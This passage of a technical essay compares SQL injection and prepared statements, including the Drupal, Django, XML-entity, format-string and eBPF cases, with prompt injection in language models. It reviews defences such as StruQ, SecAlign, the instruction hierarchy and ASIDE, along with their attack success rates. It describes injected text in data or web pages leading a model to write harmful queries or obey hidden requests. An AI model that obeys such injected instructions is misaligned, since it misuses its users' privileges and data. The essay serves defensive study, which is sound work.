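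With a single blank, a well-designed grammar can prevent unexpected inputs. One method is to give every rule its own opening and closing symbols, although Alata and Gimenez consider this too cumbersome for mainstream languages. They prove that no context-free language with infinitely many strings is safe when a template has two or more blanks. A language is context-free if it has a grammar like the toy one, where each rule expands a single placeholder regardless of what surrounds it. An infinite language of this kind either contains simple repetition, which an attacker can exploit through one blank, or allows nesting, like brackets within brackets. With nesting, some template lets an attacker open an extra level in one blank and close it in another.

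The theorem means that redesigning the grammar can't protect every template with two blanks while the language stays context-free and unlimited in length, though some of those templates may still be safe. Alata and Gimenez conclude that protocols need messages of bounded size, or fields such as a payload length, which a context-free grammar can't enforce in general. PostgreSQL's Bind message has a length field for each value.

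A single parser is a separate requirement because a program between the application and the database may also interpret the template. PDO's emulated prepared statements fail both this requirement and the channel requirement, and Kues's attack exploited the difference between PDO's parser and MySQL's.

### What can still go wrong with a value

The formula compares only the trees, not the values in the placeholders, so it doesn't guarantee that a value is true. If a customer enters a false date of birth, a prepared statement stores it unchanged. Someone who has stolen Alice's password can log in as her through a correctly constructed query.

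The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the user is authorised to access what the value refers to. The credit card page in Su and Wassermann's paper takes both the card type and the customer's name from the web request. Binding both would stop a visitor from adding an OR to the query. But unless the application checks who is asking, the visitor could still send another customer's name and get that customer's card numbers without changing the parse tree the programmer designed.

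Buro and Mastroeni give an example in which the number of values matters too. A music service lets users without a subscription add one copyrighted song a month from a list of five hits. The application pastes the song's code number into a list inside the query, so a dishonest user can add several songs by sending several numbers separated by commas. On a document-download website, the programmer wants the same kind of query to accept several numbers. Buro and Mastroeni conclude that any fixed definition of an unintended command must misjudge one of the two cases, and they propose that programmers specify which behaviour is safe in each application.

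Binding solves part of the music service's problem. One integer placeholder takes one integer, so the user can no longer add several songs at once. But the user can still send the number of a song that isn't among the five hits. Binding allows this because the number is a valid integer and leaves the tree unchanged, so the application itself has to check the number against the list.

Finally, a value that was harmless in one query may do harm in the next program that uses it. *You shall not pass* (2020) lists second-order injection among the kinds of SQL injection, and attributes it to a common misconception that data already in the database is safe. An attacker's text can be passed as a bound value and stored as ordinary data. If another part of the application later reads it back and joins it into the text of a query, the database parses it as SQL.

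The later program can also be a browser. Su and Wassermann describe an auction site that displays the text sellers enter for their items. If a seller's text contains a script and the site puts it into the page unchanged, other visitors' browsers run the script. A prepared statement would not prevent this attack, because it would correctly store the text exactly as entered, including the script.

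## What happens when untrusted input reaches the template or grammar

The login page is safe because its template is a constant written by a programmer. Many pages can't use a constant template because visitors choose how to sort a table, which columns to include in a report or which fields to search, and each choice changes the text of the query. An application can therefore bind every value correctly and still let an outsider write part of the template.

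### Names that cannot be bound

The MySQL manual page *PREPARE Statement* states that placeholders can be used only where data values belong, so they cannot replace SQL keywords or identifiers, such as table and column names. Stehule (2012), in *how postgresql passes the parameter to the function*, gave the same explanation to a PostgreSQL user puzzled by a syntax error, and added that some commands, such as DROP, accept no parameters.

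A placeholder cannot stand for a table or column name because the server checks the tables and columns before any values arrive. If a table's name were sent as a value, the server would have nothing to look up during that check.

A placeholder can seem to work for sorting when it doesn't. PostgreSQL accepts `ORDER BY $1`, but if the application binds the value `price`, the server treats it as a string, not a column name. The string is the same for every row, so the rows come back in no particular order. Using a placeholder for the direction, `ASC` or `DESC`, is a syntax error. A programmer may then paste the visitor's choice into the query instead. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists an injection flaw in the sort parameters of ProcessMaker, a business workflow program.

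The usual remedy is to let the visitor choose from a fixed list:

```
columns    = {"1": "name", "2": "city", "3": "joined"}
directions = {"up": "ASC", "down": "DESC"}

query = "SELECT name, city, joined FROM accounts ORDER BY "
        + columns[c] + " " + directions[d]
```

The values c and d are what the visitor sent. If either is missing from its list, the lookup fails and the application reports an error. The code joins strings, as the vulnerable login page did, but the programmer typed all of them, so no character from outside reaches the database. Three columns and two directions make six possible templates, which the programmer could have written out by hand.

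Stehule's own solution was to escape the table name with a PostgreSQL function made for identifiers. If that function works correctly, the visitor's text stays a single name, but it can be the name of any table. *An SQL injection against which prepared statements won't help*, a tutorial from PHP Delusions, describes a similar problem with column names. It examines a popular kind of helper function that updates a database row from a web form, binding the values but using the form's field names as column names. Although the programmer wrote the form, the browser sends the field names back along with the values, so anybody can send different ones. Escaping the names prevents injection, but a visitor can still add a field that the form never offered, such as one named after the column that marks a user as an administrator. The tutorial therefore recommends a list of allowed fields as well.

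### Drupal's array keys

Drupal is a free system for running websites, written in PHP. It used prepared statements for all its queries, but in 2014 it still had one of the most damaging SQL injection flaws on record. Horst (2014) found the cause while auditing Drupal extensions for a client of the security firm SektionEins, and describes it in *Advisory 01/2014*.

SQL's IN operator compares a column with a list of values, and each value needs its own placeholder. The programmer often can't know how many values there will be. Drupal therefore let the programmer write one placeholder and pass an array, and it expanded the template to fit:

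```
as written     SELECT * FROM users WHERE name IN (:name)
as expanded    SELECT * FROM users WHERE name IN (:name_0, :name_1)
```

The 0 and 1 are the array's keys, the labels under which PHP stores each item. Drupal's code assumed that keys were always numbers, but PHP can build an array from a web request, and the sender chooses the keys. If a key contained other text, Drupal copied it into the template as part of a placeholder's name, where the database could read part of it as SQL. The array's values were still bound correctly.

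Drupal fixed the flaw by calling `array_values()`, a PHP function that replaces an array's keys with numbers starting from zero. The flaw affected every Drupal 7 site before version 7.32, and an attacker could exploit it without an account. According to Horst, Drupal's database library also accepted several commands in one string, so an attacker could add, change or delete data, which in turn let them run PHP code on the server.

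Drupal (2014) first scored the risk at 20 out of 25 and raised it to 25 once attacks appeared. Two weeks after the release, Drupal (2014) reported in a follow-up that automated attacks had begun within hours. It advised treating every Drupal 7 site as compromised unless the owner had patched it within seven hours of the announcement. Some owners found their sites already patched, because attackers had installed the fix to keep other attackers out.

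In May 2026 the same mistake appeared in a different part of Drupal. Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) explains that user-supplied array keys reached the code that builds placeholders, in a component that runs only on sites with a PostgreSQL database. Drupal again fixed it with `array_values()`. According to Akamai's *CVE-2026-9082*, the module that serves a site's content to other programs kept the keys intact from the incoming request to the database driver.

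Drupal (2026) listed versions from 8.9 onwards as vulnerable, and anonymous visitors could again exploit the flaw. According to CyberInsider's *Drupal warns of active exploitation attempts targeting critical SQL injection flaw*, Drupal estimated that fewer than 5% of its sites were affected, a smaller reach than in 2014. The security firm Imperva counted more than 15,000 attempts against nearly 6,000 websites, though most only probed for vulnerable sites. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 22 May, two days after the patch.

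Tenable reports that the US vulnerability database scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 and rated its effects on confidentiality and integrity as low, while CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Drupal Core* (2026) gives a score of 9.8. The higher score seems closer to the truth for a vulnerable site, because Drupal itself judged that an attacker could read all non-public data and change or delete any of it.

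In both cases, a site's programmer could have written a constant template and bound every value. Drupal's library then rewrote the template using text that the programmer had no reason to consider part of the query.

### Django's connector and column names

Programmers who use Django, a Python web framework, seldom write SQL. A call such as `filter(city='Leeds', active=True)` produces a template with a placeholder for each value and AND between the conditions. An internal option, `_connector`, sets the joining word.

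Some applications collect a visitor's search terms in a Python dictionary, a set of labelled values, and pass the whole dictionary to `filter`. The labels become column names and the values become bound parameters. Until November 2025, if the dictionary had an item labelled `_connector`, Django placed that item's text between the query's conditions without checking it. A site was at risk only if its own code passed Django an untrusted dictionary. Bidart (2025), in *Django CVE-2025-64458 and CVE-2025-64459*, announced the flaw for the Django team, rated its severity "high" and announced fixes for every supported version. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *Potential SQL injection via _connector keyword argument in QuerySet and Q objects* (2025), scores it at 9.1 out of 10 and includes a note in which CISA, the day after the release, reported no known exploitation.

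Django's *Fixed CVE-2025-64459* (2025) restricts the class that combines conditions to AND, OR, XOR or no operator, and makes it report an error for anything else. This keeps injected SQL out of the template, but code that passes the class an untrusted dictionary still lets the sender choose among these operators, and using OR instead of AND can return many more rows than the programmer expected.

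Walls explains in *Q.create() doesn't validate connectors as Q.__init__() does* that Django's `Q.create()`, an internal shortcut, deliberately skips the connector check for speed, and that the documentation doesn't offer it to application programmers. People reported the missing check as a vulnerability. The Django team disagreed, arguing that nobody should use the shortcut with names that a user controls, which amounts to the trusted-author condition stated as a rule for programmers. The team is still considering adding the check if the overhead is low.

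Column aliases have repeatedly exposed Django to SQL injection. An alias is the name a query gives a result column, and like other identifiers it can't be a bound parameter. Django fixed an injection through aliases in September 2025. Its October release notes describe another, on MySQL and MariaDB, and the 5.2.11 notes describe two more.

In a February 2026 post about these reports, Django's security team suggested that a reporting tool might plausibly pass a user's dictionary straight into a query so that users could name their own totals. A user would see a name such as "Sales in March" as ordinary data. The team expects programmers to know the risks of passing unchecked input to Django's query functions, but it also accepts that people rely on Django to escape anything that resembles a parameter. It plans to redesign the code for aliases, because patching one variation at a time has led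 to a steady stream of reports about new ones, many from people using language models to generate them.

### How common SQL injection still is

SQL injection rose from third place in MITRE's 2024 list to second in 2025. The list ranks weaknesses by how many recent vulnerabilities they caused and how severe those vulnerabilities were. CIRCL's database has 28,356 records that cite SQL injection, but they cover all years, and one flaw can have several records because CIRCL combines several databases. Invicti's *SQL injection prevention cheat sheet* (2026) notes that injection is still among the top five web application risks ranked by OWASP, a non-profit security group. OWASP's category also includes other kinds of injection, such as attacks that run scripts in a visitor's browser.

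These figures are consistent with David C's remark that the attack is now rare in websites, because they count flaws in products rather than affected sites. A flaw in a plug-in with ten users can add one record to the total, and so can a flaw in Drupal. Many websites run on a few frameworks that bind values by default, so a good default can protect millions of sites without removing any records from the databases.

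CISA's catalogue is better evidence of harm because it lists only flaws that attackers have used, but it is incomplete. Tenable counted four Drupal flaws in the catalogue before the 2026 one, and the 2014 injection was not among them, even though it was exploited in automated attacks. None of these sources measures what share of websites an attacker could break into through SQL injection today, so David C's remark remains an expert's judgement. It is believable for plain injection on the login page, but Drupal and Django show that injection through names and keys has outlasted that kind, even in well-maintained software.

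### When a language model writes the query

Some applications do not use templates. An employee types a question, such as "Which customers in Leeds have ordered nothing since March?" A language model writes a SQL query to answer it, and the application runs the query. The model chooses the tables, conditions and operators for each question. No programmer wrote any part of the query, so there is no constant text to show what a programmer intended.

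Preparing the statement doesn't help, because the model still writes the query's structure. The application can send the model's query in a Parse message and bind Leeds as a value, so that Leeds can't alter the structure. But the structure itself depends on everything in the prompt, including the employee's question and perhaps notes that customers typed into their own records. A prompt injection in one of those notes could lead the model to write a harmful query in valid SQL.

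The limit therefore has to come from something the query can't change. PostgreSQL gives each connection a role, which is an account with its own privileges. An administrator can create a role that can read two tables and change none, or one that can read only views, which are stored queries exposing selected columns. Row-level policies can narrow access further, for example to customers in one sales region. The server enforces these rules on any SQL it receives.

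PostgreSQL can stop queries that run too long, but any session can change the time limit with a SQL command. The limit is therefore weak protection when a model writes the SQL, because the model can include that command.

David C recommends such safeguards outside the model to restrict what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is easy to follow when a model reads one customer's email, but a report that draws on notes by five hundred customers could use only the data that all five hundred may see, which is probably nothing useful. The developer can avoid this by keeping the notes away from the model that writes the query, because writing the SQL requires the question and the names of the tables and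 columns, but not the rows.

Even then, the permissions only limit the damage. Whoever controls the model's output can run any query the role allows, so the role should only have access to what the person asking can already see.

### XML documents that carry their own grammar

An attacker who injects SQL still has to write in a grammar that the database's makers fixed, but some formats let the sender supply part of the grammar.

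XML (Extensible Markup Language) is a format for documents and messages in which named tags enclose each piece of data. Different trades need different tags, so an XML document may begin with a document type definition, or DTD, which declares the tags and the ways they can nest. A DTD for orders might contain this line:

```
<!ELEMENT order (customer, item+)>
```

A document can include a rule that an order consists of a customer followed by one or more items. A validating parser checks the rest of the document against such rules, much as a database checks a query against the grammar of SQL.

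If the shop that receives the orders wrote the DTD, validation catches an order without a customer. But a sender who supplies the DTD can write one in which orders have no customer, and the order will be valid because validation only checks a document against the rules in its DTD. The same failure occurs when an attacker writes the SQL template. The parameters still can't change the query's structure, but this protects nothing because the attacker chose that structure.

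A DTD can also define entities, which are abbreviations. A publisher might define one for its full legal name, and the parser then replaces each reference with the full text. Entities may refer to other entities, and this allows a very small document to become enormous. Suppose the innermost entity holds s bytes of text, and each of n further entities consists of k references to the one before it. The outermost entity then expands to

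s × kⁿ bytes.

Ten references at each of nine levels produce a billion (10⁹) copies of the innermost text. If that text is three letters long, the result takes up three gigabytes, while the document itself can be smaller than a kilobyte. Each extra level adds one short line to the document and multiplies the result by ten.

XML forbids an entity to refer to itself, directly or through other entities, so the expansion always ends, but it may exhaust the computer's memory first. Since 2021, Expat, a widely used XML parser, has guarded against this by measuring the expansion. By default, it stops when the total is over eight mebibytes and more than a hundred times the size of the original input. It therefore abandons the kilobyte document at about eight megabytes, long before the expansion reaches three gigabytes.

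External entities cause a different problem. The definition gives the address of a file or network location where the parser can find the replacement text. An author can use this to keep each chapter of a book in a separate file. When a stranger supplies the definition, the parser uses the stranger's address with the server's own access. It might insert a private file into a document whose contents the stranger can later see, or contact a machine that is reachable only from the company's internal network. A size limit doesn't prevent this, because the file may be short. The usual defence is to switch off external entities or reject DTDs completely. SOAP, a protocol that programs use to exchange XML messages, doesn't allow a message to contain a DTD.

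### Format strings in C

The C language has had a small template system since the 1970s. Its `printf` function takes a format string with marked places, followed by the values to put there:

```
printf("%s owes %d pounds", name, amount);
```

In a `printf` template, `%s` marks a place for text and `%d` marks a place for a whole number. If the customer's name contains a percent sign, `printf` prints it like any other character.

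The protection disappears if the programmer writes `printf(name)`. The customer's text is now the template, and `printf` acts on any percent codes in it. Each code normally refers to a value passed by the program, but here there are none, so `printf` uses whatever is in memory where the value should be. One code, `%n`, writes to memory instead of printing. An attacker can use these effects to read secrets or take control of the program.

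The fix is to write `printf("%s", name)`, which makes the name a value again. Compilers can warn about the dangerous form. In programs built with a certain hardening option, the GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, also stops the program if a format string containing %n is in writable memory. Constants that a programmer typed are normally in read-only memory, whereas text that arrives while the program runs must be stored in writable memory. The format string's location therefore roughly indicates who wrote the template, information that a database server lacks.

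### Four responses

The simplest policy is to refuse any grammar the sender supplies. This suits receivers like SOAP servers, whose senders don't need to define anything. The receiver still needs its own grammar if it wants to check the messages.

A fixed list works when there are few choices. Six ways to sort a table are easy to write down, but a report with ten optional columns has 1,023 possible selections, even before sorting or filtering. That is too many templates to write by hand, so libraries assemble them from approved pieces. The protection then depends on the assembly code, which is where the flaws in Drupal and Django were.

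A receiver can also let the sender write freely in a language that can't express much, as when a database role has no permission to delete. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) gives the general argument. It ranks grammars by how powerful a parser must be to recognise the language. No parser for the most powerful class can be certain to finish on every input, so a malicious message could make the receiver run forever or carry out computations the sender chooses. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues advise using a parser strong enough for the language "but no stronger". They also propose narrowing the input of general-purpose components, so that a database would accept only the queries a particular application has reason to send.

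That proposal would suit model-written SQL. An application might accept only SELECT commands that read from two tables and use simple comparisons. It should enforce this with the database's own parser, because a disagreement between two parsers exposed PDO to injection.

Input in a language with little expressive power can still take a lot of time or memory to process. A set of nested entities is formally a grammar that generates exactly one string, and hardly any language is simpler than that, but the string can contain a billion copies of a word. Restrictions on what a sender may express therefore also need a limit on size or time.

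The remaining response is to check what the sender wrote before accepting it, and to limit the computing resources that both the check and the result can use. How hard the check is depends on what the receiver wants to know. Suppose a shop has a grammar H for acceptable orders, and a supplier sends a grammar G. The shop wants to know whether every document that G allows is also acceptable under H. Sassaman and colleagues point out that this question is undecidable for two arbitrary context-free grammars, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. If H is simple enough to write as a regular expression, a pattern without unlimited nesting, a program can always answer it. The shop can also easily ignore G and check each document against H as it arrives. A receiver can't do this if it has to run the supplied rules before there is any output to inspect, as when a customer gives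 a language model service a schema.

### Checking programs in the Linux kernel

The most ambitious checker in common use is the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can access all of the computer's memory, so a mistake in its code can crash the machine or expose everything on it. Administrators still want to add small pieces of code to it, for instance to count network packets or drop unwanted ones. eBPF lets them send a program to the running kernel, and the verifier accepts or rejects it.

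The verifier first maps the program's jumps and rejects the program if it contains unreachable instructions or jumps outside itself. It then steps through the paths the program could take, without running it. Along each path, it records what kind of value each of eleven registers (the processor's working slots) may hold, and within what range. If the program reads byte i of a packet, the verifier looks for an earlier test on that path that guarantees the packet is long enough. If there is none, it rejects the program, even if every real packet would have been long enough.

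Checking every path can take a long time, since twenty independent yes-or-no branches give 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million. The verifier skips a path when it has already checked an equivalent situation, and since 2019 it has rejected any program that makes it process more than a million instructions. Earlier versions also banned loops, but newer ones allow a loop if the verifier can follow it to its end within the limit. Some safe programs fail these tests, and programmers have to rewrite them.

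The verifier is a complicated program, and an error in it can be worse than having no verifier, because the kernel trusts any program the verifier approves. In March 2020, the researcher Manfred Paul demonstrated such an error at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. The verifier miscalculated the range of values after certain 32-bit operations, so it approved a program that could read and write memory out of bounds. An ordinary user could exploit this to take full control of the machine.

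Researchers also found that some approved programs could leak data through speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next, runs them early and leaves traces of the result. The verifier still examines every program, but since version 5.16, released in January 2022, the kernel has by default accepted eBPF programs only from users to whom an administrator has given the necessary privileges.

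## Why a language model's prompt has no place for parameters

Prepared statements rely on three conditions, which are a trustworthy author for the instructions, a separate channel for the data and a single parser that decides the structure. The recruiter's CV screening tool meets the first because the developer wrote the instruction to score each CV and no applicant can edit it. However, a prompt only partly separates the data from the instructions, and no single parser decides its structure.

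### One sequence with role markers

Most applications no longer join the developer's text and the applicant's text themselves. Instead, they send a list of messages, each labelled with a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person making the request, and tool for material from elsewhere, such as a web page. So far this resembles PostgreSQL's Parse and Bind messages.

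But the model accepts only one sequence of tokens, so a library joins the messages according to a chat template, a layout chosen by the model's maker. Unlike a query template, a chat template doesn't determine what happens next. For the CV tool, the sequence starts with the developer's instruction, between markers that open and close the system message. The CV follows between another pair of markers, and a final marker opens the model's reply.

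The markers are special tokens with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. An applicant can type a marker's characters, but a well-written library turns them into ordinary tokens. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that no message can break out of its role. Special tokens are sturdier than escaping, and closer to the length field that PostgreSQL reads before each bound value.

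The markers that separate the roles in a prompt reach the model intact, but they influence its reply only as much as training has made them. PostgreSQL never runs its SQL parser on a bound value, whereas a language model applies the same calculation to every token, including the markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by the style of a text than by its role marker.

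SQLCHECK put markers around outside text in a query, and these were enough because a parser enforced them. A prompt can also have markers around outside text, but no parser enforces them.

Reading the developer's text first doesn't help either. Many services process a long system message once and store the intermediate results, which looks like preparing a statement. But the stored results contain no final decision about what the model will do. The guarantee for prepared statements came from the equation structure(T, d) = parse(T), where the data d has dropped out of the right-hand side. For a model, the corresponding quantity is

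P(w | T, d),

the probability of each possible next token w given the developer's text T and the data d, and here d never drops out.

### Only a next token

David C's main objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. In SQL, an instruction is something the database does and data is something it stores or uses, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He calls the comparison dangerous because people with experience in web security may expect a remedy like the parameterised query. The NCSC had itself encouraged the comparison. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), it had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be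 the "SQL injection of the future".

The next-token argument doesn't prove that a remedy is impossible. A database also handles only bytes at some level, and the program that processes them distinguishes code from values. A model could conceivably predict next tokens and still ignore every instruction in a CV. But nobody can currently confirm that a given model does this, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and no known method extracts a reliable rule from them.

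A rule for what the data may change is also hard to define. In a query, data may change the results but not the structure, but a model's reply has no such division. If a CV mentions ten years of relevant experience, the score should rise, while an order to approve the candidate should leave it the same, yet both sentences work by changing the probabilities of the tokens in the score.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states that, for models that use tools, a message "is not inherently an instruction or data". In its example, the same email is only information in one conversation but in another implies a request to share project details, which the system message forbids. Users sometimes want the model to follow a document, such as an installation guide, and the model would have to refuse if it could treat the guide only as data.

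### The confused deputy

David C proposes viewing the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that misuses its privileges at the request of a user who lacks them. Suppose a company's print service can read every file on the network, and an employee who may not open the salary list asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, it prints the list, even though the employee hasn't injected any code. The usual fix is to make the service check the employee's permissions instead, which it can do because every print request includes the sender's name.

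An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can also send messages is in a similar position, because it holds its owner's privileges while processing other people's text. But its decision to send a message depends on the whole prompt, and there is no reliable record of whose words led to it, so there is no name to check. David C's view is that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the attack less likely and less harmful.

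He therefore advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text into the prompt could use any tool the model can use. If that risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system. He distrusts products marketed as able to stop prompt injection, and filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He recommends logging the model's tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack.

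### StruQ and SecAlign

David C describes training models to prioritise instructions as an attempt to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. That is fair, but such attempts have achieved a good deal, and one of the first, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), was explicitly modelled on the prepared statement. *StruQ* traces the problem back to payphones. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a toy whistle of the right pitch could get someone free calls, until the networks moved the signals to a separate channel. StruQ likewise takes the developer's instruction and the data as two separate inputs.

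An ordinary program joins the instructions and the data with reserved tokens, after deleting any text in the data that spells one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing text can join what was on either side of it into another reserved token. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to ignore instructions in the data. They left half of the examples in a public set of tasks unchanged. In the other half, whenever a task came with data, they added an unrelated instruction to the data and kept the answer to the original task as the correct one.

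The StruQ paper tested two models of seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 208 tasks, mostly with an added instruction to print a certain word. Handwritten injections succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended models and at most 2% of the time against StruQ. The strongest automated attack succeeded in 97% of tasks with one undefended model and 99% with the other, and StruQ reduced these rates to 58% and 56%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The models and figures are now out of date, but the gap between handwritten and automated attacks has persisted.

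Later in 2024, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, offered an explanation for it. StruQ's training rewards the right reply without penalising the wrong one. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᴸ possible replies of length L, so making one good reply more likely may barely affect a particular bad one. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For each prompt with an injected instruction, y⁺ is a reply to the developer and y⁻ is a reply to the injection, and training minimises

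−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The quantity falls when y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻. Nobody has to write attacks for the training set, because each injected instruction is another task from the same collection.

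Against the strongest attacks, SecAlign's failure rate was 1% for a Mistral model and 8% for a Llama 3 model, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. The test was severe, because the simulated attackers had full access to the models' internals, which most real attackers lack. But in the format used for the Mistral model, only a space separated the instruction from the data, so the 1% result is very unlikely to have come from the model recognising a marker between them.

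*Meta-SecAlign*, by some of the same researchers, suggests where it may have come from. SecAlign's training always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the model sometimes ignored the user's own request and returned an empty reply. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for models that use tools, it completed 6.2% of tasks, down from 59.8%. None of the injections there succeeded, but a model that completes so few tasks is also unlikely to carry out an injected one.

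The remedy was to put about half of the injections at the start of the data and to take the training replies from the model itself instead of an outdated one. The retrained model completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the original, and Chen and colleagues can't fully explain why. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7%. With Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, the rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The 70-billion-parameter model also got better at treating commands as text. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. Yet an attack optimised against the finished model succeeded in 47.1% of cases, and Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved".

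### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI has taken a different approach, with more than two levels of trust. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare the models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges. Citing Su and Wassermann, they give SQL injection as an example of a problem that programmers solved by no longer treating user input as privileged instructions. They rank system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs.

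The researchers chose not to train the model to ignore all lower-ranked instructions, because that would make it much less useful. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across different ranks and trained the model to reply as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For conflicting instructions, which included every instruction on a web page, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust in all their tests, even against kinds of attack missing from its training, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests. This result, too, comes from an early generation of models.

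Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as an exact rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the developer asks for Spanish and the user asks for fewer than fifty words, the model should do both. If the user asks for English, the model should ignore the request.

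Even a model that followed this rule perfectly would have no place for parameters. A bound value can never add a condition to a query, but under the hierarchy, text from a tool can add a condition to the reply whenever it is compatible with everything ranked above it. If a web page contains a request to recommend a product, and nothing in the higher-ranked messages rules that out, the formula requires the model to comply. A developer can close such gaps with stricter instructions, but only the gaps they anticipate.

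Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks where a short program could check whether it had followed the higher-ranked instruction. Throughout training, another model wrote new attacks, adapting them as GPT-5-Mini improved. The share of injection attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted in OpenAI's fixed collection rose from 44% to 100%.

They also paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those in its training. Those who succeeded at each kind of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The testers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They broke 36.2% of the tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, or 7.1% when a second check screened the replies. The tasks differed from those in the fixed collection, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the model could clearly still fail despite a perfect score on that collection. Adaptive testing, in which attackers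 adjust to the defence, has broken many defences of this kind.

In the largest effort so far, from July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. This took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. The attacking model, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, broke every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was four months older, on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most robust model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

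### Different embeddings for instructions and data

StruQ, SecAlign and the hierarchy all rely on training a model to respect markers, whereas ASIDE changes how the model represents the data. A token enters a model as an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. Ordinarily the word "approve" has the same embedding in the developer's instruction as in a CV, so the model must infer from context which of the two it is processing.

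*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token a second embedding, which is used when the token appears in data. The second embedding is made by taking the numbers in the original in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application knows where each piece of text came from, so the software can rotate only the data's tokens. Nothing an applicant types can undo the rotation. The method adds no model parameters and works with existing models after some further training.

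The researchers trained six small models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models without the rotation but with markers around the data and an explanation of the markers. The main test used 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. The researchers placed an unrelated instruction in one part or the other, and a model scored well if it followed that instruction when it appeared among the instructions and ignored it when it appeared in the data. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in the quality of the models' answers.

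It also reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% in one collection and from 45.6% to 28.1% in a harder one. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions instead, and the model followed the injected words almost twice as often.

Zverev and colleagues also examined the internals of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the rotation, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with perfect accuracy from the first layer. In the ordinary version, it could do so reliably only after several layers. Yet 41.3% of attacks in the harder collection succeeded with the rotation, only slightly fewer than the 43.3% without it. In those cases the model followed the attacker's words even though information about who wrote them was present inside it, whereas a database's input function can't follow instructions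 in the data it receives.

The method has so far been tested only in single-turn exchanges where the application knows each token's role in advance. Zverev and colleagues see it as something to combine with other defences.

### Failure rates and rules

A failure rate describes the attacks in a test. The guarantee for a prepared statement covers every value that the server accepts, including those that nobody has thought of. If an attack on a model succeeds with probability p, and the attacker can make n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

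1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Guo and colleagues' testers succeeded in about 0.4% of their attempts on the trained model. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks may resist every attack and others may fail after a few, but an attacker can look for the weak ones.

Failure rates also vary with the subject, whereas a parser applies the same rules to any subject. In the tests for *Meta-SecAlign*, GPT-5 followed 0.2% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, but 52.6% in a collection of general tasks where the injected instructions were harmless. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the general tasks allowed six tries each, but the model seems to have learned to resist suspicious actions far better than it learned to ignore instructions in data.

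Prepared statements have also failed, as they did in PDO. But each failure came from a specific place in the code, and once programmers corrected it, the mistake was gone for every input. When an injection gets past a model, developers have no faulty line to correct. They can add the attack to the training data, which makes similar attacks less likely to work.

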